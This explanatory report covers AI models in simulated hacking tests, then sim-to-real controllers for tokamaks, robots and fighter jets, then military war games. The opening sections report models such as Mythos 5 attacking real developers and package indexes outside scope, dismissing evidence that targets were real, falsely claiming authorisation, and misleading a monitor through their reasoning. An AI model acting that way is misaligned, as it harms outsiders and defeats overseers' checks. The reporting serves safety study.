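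Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that the wording of a question can change the answer. It therefore also used tools that try to read a model's internal activity directly. One of them turns that activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this tool's output described the environment as real. Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence of hidden doubt, because the tool sometimes makes things up.

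### Facts and permissions

A model's actions are easier to measure than its beliefs. Anthropic chose points in the records, edited what its models had just read, restarted them from there, and counted how often they went ahead.

| Model and moment | What Anthropic added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | Signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside its sandbox in about 45% either way |
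| Mythos 5, with the same signs | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | A registration record showing an established business | Acted against the website in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
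| Opus 4.7, at the same point | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only by reading |
| Opus 4.7, at the same point | A firm note to the model that access was prohibited | Never acted |

The most troubling result in the table is that Mythos 5 went ahead about as often after seeing signs that the situation was real as it had before. The signs changed what it wrote, and may have persuaded it. In one replay, it wrote that PyPI looked like either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

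The rates are uncertain. Each replay began with a record of the model's earlier misconduct, and the model may simply have continued it. In the longer replays, another model had to invent the responses of the outside systems. Language models also did most of the classifying. But these problems affected the edited and unedited replays alike, so the differences between them are more reliable than the rates.

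The effect of a reminder fades, which matters for any long task. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder, and even one turn between the reminder and the action cut its rate of stopping from 90 to 55 per cent. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's recent actions influence it more than an earlier instruction. The company found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. An instruction given at the start might have more influence than a reminder given in the middle, but many more actions would have passed by the time it was needed.

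Opus 4.7 instead misjudged what it was allowed to do. When asked during its attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time. In 75 per cent of its answers, it also claimed authority to access the system. When the researchers asked who had granted that authority, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake. None of its written reasoning called the environment simulated, but 87 per cent of it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. Better judgement about what was real would therefore not have prevented either attack.

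### A replica of the whole internet

Anthropic's research model tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. The exercise automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it, reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real. The security certificates matched the genuine ones, but one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection by that route. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

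A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66 per cent of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of replays. The idea that the whole internet is a replica is far-fetched, but it is convenient for a model with a task to finish, because it can explain any evidence. For example, the model can treat a genuine certificate as a sign that the replica is a good one.

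The model eventually stopped after seeing a real company's name, the behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July. When the researchers replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every ten actions had the same, independent probability of a stop, the model would have had a 50 per cent chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But its decisions may not be independent, and a model that has explained away one warning could do the same with the next.

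Giving the model a way to quit worked much better. Anthropic added an instruction that if a fault had made the task impossible, the model could end it with a command, without penalty, by giving a valid reason. When the run was replayed from the moment the model discovered that its target had gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, after the model had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

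The early Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped it from working. The model had cut off its own target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. It tried to give up eight times. A working exit would probably have prevented that incident. But in ordinary tests, a model that can leave freely may give up on problems it could have solved, and the testers would then underestimate it.

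### Knowing and attacking anyway

In the UK incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub, the website where programmers share code, was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It still treated the developers it encountered there as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run in a simulator, starting just before the model submitted malicious code to the volunteer's project.

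In long runs, software periodically replaces the full record with a summary so that it fits in the model's context window. The summary in this run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the model's earlier guess that they were simulated appeared as fact in its later steps. The researchers corrected those words, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was live.

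After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions in place, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in each of 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in three of 25 replays.

Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. That finding depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

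The institute also collected 15 kinds of bad argument from the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers now keep such files. Another was that a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This argument used a reason to stop as evidence that the model could continue. Mythos 5 used the bad arguments more than any other model tested.

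Such reasoning can also disable a second safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitor, itself a language model, that checks records after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

The bias may come partly from training. Models learn many tasks in simulated environments, where "this is only a simulation" is usually true. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this idea to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. In one, it used a colleague's payment card without clear permission on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Such excuses became rarer as training went on, so the company does not think that training consistently rewarded them. It has found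 no single cause.

Anthropic is more confident that removing a few training exercises from Mythos 5 was a mistake. The exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained a version with them but released the one without them, partly because staff found it more usable. In a later experiment, more exercises of this type lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of one to ten.

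### Newer models and awareness of being tested

Both organisations built simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would do the same. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. The UK institute counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
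|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The newer models did better in both columns, but the remaining rates depend on what each column counts. A fake identity is enough to count in Anthropic's column, while the UK column counts only attempts at the last step of the attack. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the model running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour.

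In Anthropic's exercise, every model that did severe harm had first said something in its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, so the models were right this time. This type of experiment cannot easily distinguish biased reasoning from a correct guess.

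Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suspected that it was in a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of the UK runs. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. They may have improved, or they may have recognised the kind of test in which attacking a stranger counts against them, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell which. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

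As models get better at recognising tests, testers will want to make the tests more realistic. This would improve measurement, but it may also make models more confused about what is real, because a model trained in convincing copies of the internet has good reason to suspect that the real internet is another copy.

### METR's inquiry

These findings come from the company that trained Mythos 5 and the institute that ran one of the faulty tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The UK institute is also giving METR access to its records for a separate review.

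METR does not appear to have published either inquiry by early December 2026. Its recent reports on Anthropic deal with other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for that assessment, so even when the incident inquiry appears, outsiders may not be able to check all of it.

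### What a 1 per cent chance requires

A model does not have to be sure that a target is real before it should stop. Let p be the chance that the target is real, R the reward for success if it is only a test, and H the harm if it is not. Acting is worthwhile on average only if:

(1 − p) × R > p × H

Suppose that the chance p that the target is real is 1 per cent, the reward R for acting on a fake target is 1 and the harm H from acting on a real one is 1,000. The expected gain is 0.99 and the expected harm is 10, so acting is wrong even though the target is 99 per cent likely to be fake. Acting breaks even when p is R ÷ (R + H), or about 0.1 per cent. The rule still lets a model act when the possible harm is small, because for a harm of 1 the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. A model can therefore read a public web page while unsure whether its situation is real, but it needs to be nearly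 certain that the situation is fake before it publishes malware.

By this standard, Mythos 5's own estimate of the chance that its target was real was too high to justify proceeding. Asked for that estimate at its 81st action, it answered 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was then proceeding, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. With a harm of 1,000, even 1 per cent is ten times too high. The next step was only to register an account, and the model promised to stop if it met what looked like genuine identity checks, but it needed the account to publish the package.

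The exchange also shows the rule's weakness, which is that the model supplies p and can keep arguing until p is small enough for it to continue. Evidence to justify such a small p is also hard to find. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's runs are real and that it correctly identifies half of its tests as simulations. Then about 1.5 per cent of its statements that it is in a simulation would be wrong (0.0076 ÷ 0.5076), which is 15 times the break-even chance for a harm of 1,000.

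### Acting as if everything were real

Models could avoid having to judge whether a situation is real by always behaving as if it were. Anthropic partly takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Consistent behaviour would also make safety tests more informative. If Opus 4 had behaved the same way whether or not it thought the blackmail scenario was real, the test would have been a better guide to how it would behave in a real company.

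Treating every simulation as real mainly undermines tests of ability. A model that assumed every practice network belonged to a stranger and refused to touch it would score zero on a hacking test, however skilled it was. War games and fiction have a similar problem, since a model playing a ruthless general would be of little use if it treated every simulated casualty as real.

A model that treats a situation as real can avoid much of this drawback by acting only with permission. Human security testers routinely break into live systems whose owners have hired them. They need to check only that a system is on the agreed list, not whether it is real. A model could follow the same rule on a practice network if the testers had written the list correctly. This rule may also be easier for some models to follow, since Opus 4.7 ignored proof that the company was real but obeyed a clear prohibition.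 In a war game, a model could similarly be allowed to give orders within the game but not to use any tool connected to something outside it.

Current models do not follow such a rule reliably. Mythos 5, for example, stopped following a reminder within three turns. Some tests also need a model that does not hold back at all. To find out the most its models can do, Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training and so cannot be relied on to avoid harming other people's computers.

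## Control software trained in simulators and moved to weapons and machines

Engineers also move software from simulations to the real world on purpose. They train a controller on a simulated aircraft or robot, where a crash does no damage, and then connect it to a real one. The controller learns a policy, which is a rule that turns its observations into actions. Sim-to-real transfer means running that policy on a physical machine.

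### From simulator to machine

One of the best-known cases comes from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second in TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

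The team began with a simulator that calculated how the plasma's shape and current respond to the coils. It left out some other physics to reduce the computation each run needed. The team also simulated flaws in the real equipment, such as sensor noise and power supply delays.

The policy then learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, a reward function scored how close the plasma was to its targets and heavily penalized forbidden states. A learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days.

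A policy trained on a single simulated machine may come to depend on details that the real machine does not share. Engineers therefore change the simulator's physics at random between runs, a method called domain randomisation. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments. They did not give the policy these values, so it had to learn actions that worked across the whole range.

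The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that randomisation covers only the properties engineers choose to vary. Another review, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), describes a 2018 project in which randomisation was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. The researchers first had to model its motors more accurately, and then randomised only what was still uncertain.

Engineers can next test with real hardware in the loop, connecting the actual control computer, and sometimes the actual motors, to the simulator, which supplies invented sensor readings and receives the commands. The missile on a laboratory bench that responds to artificial radar echoes is being tested this way. The test can reveal that a computer is too slow, or that someone has reversed a signal, before the mistake damages a machine. Speed mattered on TCV, where the policy had 50 millionths of a second for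 each calculation.

The last step is to run the policy on the real machine. On TCV, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time. The team did no further training on the machine. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm. The team had considered 2 cm a reasonable target. The same method kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

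### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a policy's value can differ between the simulator and the real world. Value is the total reward the policy can expect, with each step's reward counting g times as much as the one before, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1 ÷ (1 − g).

Suppose that the simulator's rewards are exact but its predictions are slightly off. At each step, it gives every possible outcome a probability. Add up the absolute differences between these probabilities and the real ones, and call the largest total that can occur e. Then:

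error in the policy's value ≤ (g × e) ÷ (2 × (1 − g)²)

Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the highest possible value 100. Let e be 0.01. The simulator then puts at most half a percentage point of probability on the wrong outcomes, since the total counts each misplaced bit twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The lemma allows an error of:

(0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5

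A policy worth 90 in this nearly perfect simulator might therefore be worth only 40.5 on the real machine. The allowance is so large because the simulator can be slightly wrong at every step, and these errors accumulate. With g at 0.99, about a hundred future steps account for most of the weight in the policy's value.

The figure is a worst case, which assumes that every error occurs where it does the most damage and that the machine never recovers. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the formula is too pessimistic even on those assumptions, because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 100 per cent. They derive the exact limit, which is about 33.1 for the same numbers.

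Their example of a system that reaches this limit can be pictured as a machine that might break down. In the simulator, the machine earns the full reward at every step for ever. In reality, it has a 0.5 per cent chance per step of breaking down, after which it earns nothing. Its value is 100 in the simulator and about 66.9 in reality.

Many real errors do much less harm than the worst case, because a controller measures the result of each action and adjusts the next one. If the plasma drifts a little further than the simulator predicted, the policy can push it back a ten-thousandth of a second later. But a controller cannot correct an error after an aircraft has hit the ground, so the worst case describes rare, irreversible failures better than it describes ordinary inaccuracy.

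Engineers can rarely use the lemma to certify a machine, because e has to cover every situation the policy might enter, including ones nobody has measured.

### Policies that profit from a simulator's mistakes

Training makes those unmeasured situations more important. The algorithm tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, including any that score well only because the simulator is wrong. A more thorough search is more likely to find such behaviours.

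*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot controlled by a policy trained in a simulator. In early experiments, the policy learned rapid, jerky leg motions that pushed the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward, but the same motions did not move the real robot forward. The problem was how the simulator handled contact between the feet and the floor. The team changed the softness and damping of the simulated contact, then sent the simulated motors high-frequency commands to check that the robot no longer slid along the ground.

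Engineers can train a policy to avoid conditions where they know the simulator is wrong. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some plasma conditions poorly, so they penalized the policy for entering those conditions and ended the simulated run when it did. This does not help with simulator errors that nobody has found yet.

Such mistakes can be common. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as walls and gaps, using standard parts. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but when the researchers built all 15, none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears moved out of mesh. In the simulator, for instance, one type of pin resisted turning more than five times as strongly as the real pin did.

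An agent then corrected the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failures. After that, 66 per cent of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The figure was 73 per cent on the two easier levels, and rose to 93 per cent after the agents had seen videos of their failures and redesigned the robots. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a design needed only one success in up to three tries. They also come from toy-sized, snap-fit machines, which probably fail in more ways than a tokamak's coils do.

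A simulator can become more accurate on average but less useful for training a control policy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) gave extra training to 18 copies of a published neural network that had learned to predict a four-legged robot's motion. All 18 then predicted the motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh tested the policies in a second simulator, not on a robot, so the result is weak evidence about real walking.

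Even a perfect simulator would not prevent every surprise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the TCV project, on an early policy that held the plasma steady with coils intended for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The problem was in the reward, not the simulation of the plasma, because the reward omitted the strain, which any human engineer would have known to avoid. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to use the policy again in case something broke. The team took those coils out of the policy's control and trained it again.

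### Later fusion experiments and power grids

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar controller on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in California. They could switch it on near the end of a plasma shot, so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' experiment. In the first trial, they left the machine's usual fast stabiliser on. In the next, they let the controller run for three seconds instead of half a second and turned the stabiliser off partway through.

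In the longer trial, the heating was stronger than in the shot the team had based the training on. The policy kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The team trained later controllers with a different treatment of plasma pressure, and these kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists further work on three Chinese devices, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy for controlling a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France. The policy has run only in simulation, and the paper proposes staged tests on existing tokamaks.

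Simulator-trained control of power grids seems to be at an earlier stage. The policies decide, for example, how to reroute current when a line is close to overheating. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines a policy with a "shield", software that checks actions for safety while the system runs. Its larger test grid had 59 lines and existed only in a simulator called Grid2Op. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also used Grid2Op, and measured the time each decision took in milliseconds, because a slow policy would be useless in a control room.

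Live tests are harder to arrange on a grid than on a tokamak, where a plasma shot lasts seconds and operators can usually start another after a failure. A grid has to run all the time, and a bad decision can leave customers without power. Grid companies could begin in shadow mode, in which the policy receives live data but does not control anything, though this would not show how the grid responds to the policy's actions.

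### Fighter aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. The next year, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, four teams loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, and flew it over California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the opponents and weapons were still simulated and a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

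According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the X-62A had made 21 test flights for the programme by September 2023, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

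If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were little more than a second from colliding at their nearest. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the AI would turn away might have reacted too late, so the flights also relied on the AI to keep its distance. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Pentagon statement that the team had trained and tested the software to avoid collisions and follow the rules of combat training. The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop who won.

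The safety pilots and the aircraft's automatic safety system also made the work faster. According to an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team could fly an AI agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. The official called live flights "critical" for checking how the simulator differed from reality.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the programme's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with a fleet of autonomous combat drones. The X-62A's record is weaker evidence for those drones than for the aircraft itself, because a drone has no pilot on board to take over. Kendall also argued that a human who tries to intervene in such a fight will lose, which would make a remote safety pilot unattractive in combat. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but a test with a safety pilot differs from combat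 because a human is ready to take over.

In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab gave an AI agent control of its Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. The German defence company Helsing (2025) had trained the agent, called Centaur, in simulation, and says it can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. Centaur flew the manoeuvres for a long-range fight, in which the pilots cannot see each other, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. In flights on 28 May and 3 June, a second Gripen with a human pilot played the opponent.

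Saab (2025) reports three flights in this first series. The team varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off the data that normally comes from command centres, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). Switching off that data is a useful test of whether a policy depends on information it might lose in war. But Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" is hard to assess, because the companies' announcements do not give the results of the engagements.

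Both programmes separated control of the aircraft from control of its weapons. The AI flew a real aircraft, but the weapons were simulated on the X-62A's first flights, and on the Gripen the pilot received the command to fire. A mistake in the simulator could have caused a crash, but launching a missile would have required another step.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

A widely repeated story about a military drone simulation describes events that never happened, even in a simulator. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that had learned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator to approve each strike. According to PolitiFact, he said the drone's training had taught it to value destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked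 the operator. After it was trained not to attack the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The War Zone and many others reported this as an Air Force test. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, saying Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* also quotes him saying "we've never run that experiment".

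Whoever made up the story chose the reward, the available targets and the outcome, so it is not evidence of what a trained drone would do. It does describe a plausible design error, a reward that counts destroyed targets without penalizing harm to the operator. A similar omission allowed the TCV policy to strain its machine. If the Air Force had run such a simulation and seen this result, the simulator would have served its purpose, since the engineers would have found the error without anyone getting hurt.

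### What free failures are worth

Simulators make training safer because a control policy starts with no skill and learns largely by failing. A fighter aircraft cannot crash thousands of times while its software learns to fly, and the same process would cause expensive damage to a tokamak. Simulators also let engineers rehearse emergencies they would never create on purpose, such as an engine failure close to the ground.

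The argument is weaker for machines that are cheap to repair. Lupu and colleagues also trained their robot without a simulator, and it learned to walk in about an hour of real-world experience. Its parts cost about $2,200, and its owners can print new legs. Training on the real machine avoids simulator errors, but it would be reckless with an F-16.

Dangerous machines get too few real tests to prove that they are safe. Suppose that all 21 X-62A flights carried the same risk and that none had an accident. If the risk were 13 per cent per flight, that record would still occur about one time in twenty (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). Confidence that the real risk was lower comes much more from the safety pilots, the engineering and the simulations than from the number of flights. The team also kept changing the software, so the 21 flights did not all test the same program.

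A simulator can supply thousands of flights that would otherwise be missing, but it can reveal only the kinds of failure its builders included. The robots in RoboBuilder passed every simulated test, but their joints came apart on the real course. Engineers can use simulation to reject bad policies cheaply, but they still need real tests to find the simulator's mistakes. During those tests, the machine needs a way to stop that does not depend on the policy or the simulator, such as a pilot with a working switch.

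## How war games and forecasts have changed real decisions

A war game influences events through the people who read its results, and sometimes through an opponent who mistakes it for preparation for war. Engineers can't disconnect that influence as they would a faulty control policy on an aircraft. It is also hard to prove, because officials rarely write down everything that led them to a decision, and people remember the few games that seemed to come true.

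### How doubt gets lost between a game and its readers

Designers begin a war game by choosing the scenario, each side's forces and what the weapons can do. The players make their moves, and umpires, also called "control" or the "white cell", rule on what happened. The umpires use their own judgement, which is called "free adjudication", or rely on rules or computer models. Analysts then write a report, and senior officials read it or, more often, a summary of it.

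Each stage of a war game, from design to summary, hides some of the uncertainty in the result. A designer may know that a missile's range is a guess, but the players have to treat it as a fact for the game to start. An umpire who gives an attack a 60 per cent chance of sinking a ship still has to announce whether the ship sank. The analysts record the sinking, and whoever writes the summary reports only that the fleet lost.

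Suppose one side's victory depends on four such judgements, each 80 per cent likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. An official who reads "Blue won" is therefore probably relying on at least one wrong judgement, although it may not have changed the winner. Replaying the game with different judgements would show which ones affect the outcome, but large games cost so much that sponsors usually run them only once.

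The papers from a week-long game on Vietnam in July 1965 show how little of a game may reach senior officials. The players were officers up to the rank of major general and civilians of similar standing. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* contains a brief summary, the script of a video about the game, and a transcript of what senior officials said after watching the video.

Computer models make umpires' rulings more consistent, but they can also hide how uncertain those rulings are. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a recent US Naval War College game in which more than 700 people played for nine 20-hour days. The college relied mainly on models for its rulings because it wanted accurate combat results that would apply to the real world. A computed loss of six ships can be no more accurate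 than the weapons data used to calculate it, even though it looks more exact than an umpire's guess.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 6 to 9 April 1964, the Pentagon played a war game to test the strategies officials were proposing for an escalating war in Vietnam. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game had three teams of about 15 people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The umpires decided outcomes using their own judgment rather than fixed rules. The agency ran a second game, SIGMA II-64, that September.

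In both games, US bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South, and the US players were drawn into a larger war, as the historian H. R. McMaster recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and landed Marines at Da Nang the same month. The usual verdict is the one in the headline of a Los Angeles Times article by Kempster (1985), *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

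The forecast was good on the main point but had little visible effect. The Hoover Institution lists the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, the Air Force general Curtis LeMay and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Earle Wheeler, among the players in the series. These men did not have to rely on a summary for the warning, yet the government still chose the course that had failed in the game.

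Officials had some reasons to discount the game's warning. Umpires decided the outcomes using their own judgement, so a sceptic could reply that the game showed only what they already believed about bombing. The game also tested an escalating strategy without showing that any alternative would turn out better, so an official who thought withdrawal would be a disaster could accept the warning and still prefer to bomb. The games may have made some players more cautious without leaving a record, but that would be difficult to establish now.

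The Hoover Institution adds that the games correctly predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. But the people who wrote and played the games knew the military's plans, and some later helped carry them out, so the matching dates may only show that the same people made similar choices twice. The prediction about North Vietnam's response is better evidence of foresight, because no American player controlled that response.

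The Pentagon also played senior-level games three or four times a year, which would make thirty or forty in a decade. A few would resemble later events by chance, even if the method had no value. A historian judging the method would also have to count the failed forecasts, which newspapers rarely report.

A correct forecast can still come too late to change a decision. The players in SIGMA II-65 met from 26 to 30 July 1965. On 28 July, President Johnson announced that he was raising the number of US troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

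### Internal Look, July 1990

US Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. Through the 1980s, its regular exercise, Internal Look, was about stopping a Soviet invasion of Iran. For the July 1990 exercise, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the command, replaced the Soviet threat with Saddam Hussein's army, according to the encyclopedia entry *Exercise Internal Look*. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

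Schwarzkopf's memoir, *It Doesn't Take a Hero* (1992), tells the best-known story about the exercise. His message centre was passing on real intelligence about the Middle East along with invented reports for the players. The real and invented reports on Iraq became so alike that the staff had to stamp the invented ones "Exercise Only". The stamp kept simulated data separate from real intelligence, which NORAD had failed to do in 1979.

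Schwarzkopf had changed the scenario because he considered Iraq the most likely danger, and his staff had based the invented reports on what they knew of the Iraqi army. This explains the striking resemblance between the reports and the real events. The anecdote comes from one participant, who wrote it down after winning the war, though he had no obvious reason to make up the stamp.

By his own account, when Schwarzkopf briefed the Secretary of Defense on 1 August, he expected Iraq to take only part of Kuwait, such as a disputed oilfield. A major Iraqi offensive began within a day. He had just rehearsed for such an offensive, so his expectation suggests that his staff had not treated the exercise as a forecast.

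Internal Look probably helped with the deployment that followed. The staff had just practised working together on a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia, and in August they used that draft to begin sending troops there. But they had not finished the detailed schedule of which units would travel when, and had to build much of it during the crisis. The exercise influenced the war mainly as training, as its designers intended, though no one knows how much slower the deployment would have been without it.

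### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the experiment Millennium Challenge 2002, and the US military's Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas for winning quickly with better information. It took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. The experiment was set in 2007 and combined computer simulation with real troops at nine training sites.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the war game, based on interviews with most of the senior officials. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the 350 people on Blue, the American side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90 people on Red, which played a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the commander of Joint Forces Command, promised beforehand that the game would be "free play" and that Red could win.

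Blue sent Red an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming whatever he did, so he struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and attacked with speedboats full of explosives. He sent his orders by courier instead of by radio. In Zenko's account, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes.

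The umpires overruled most of this. Van Riper described what happened in a report that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the simulated hits and found heavy losses, but the umpires counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

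The first count was also flawed, because an error in how the organisers had joined the simulations together stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down Red's air-launched missiles. But this error does not explain the defeat. When the naval officer removed all the hits from those missiles, Blue got back only one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

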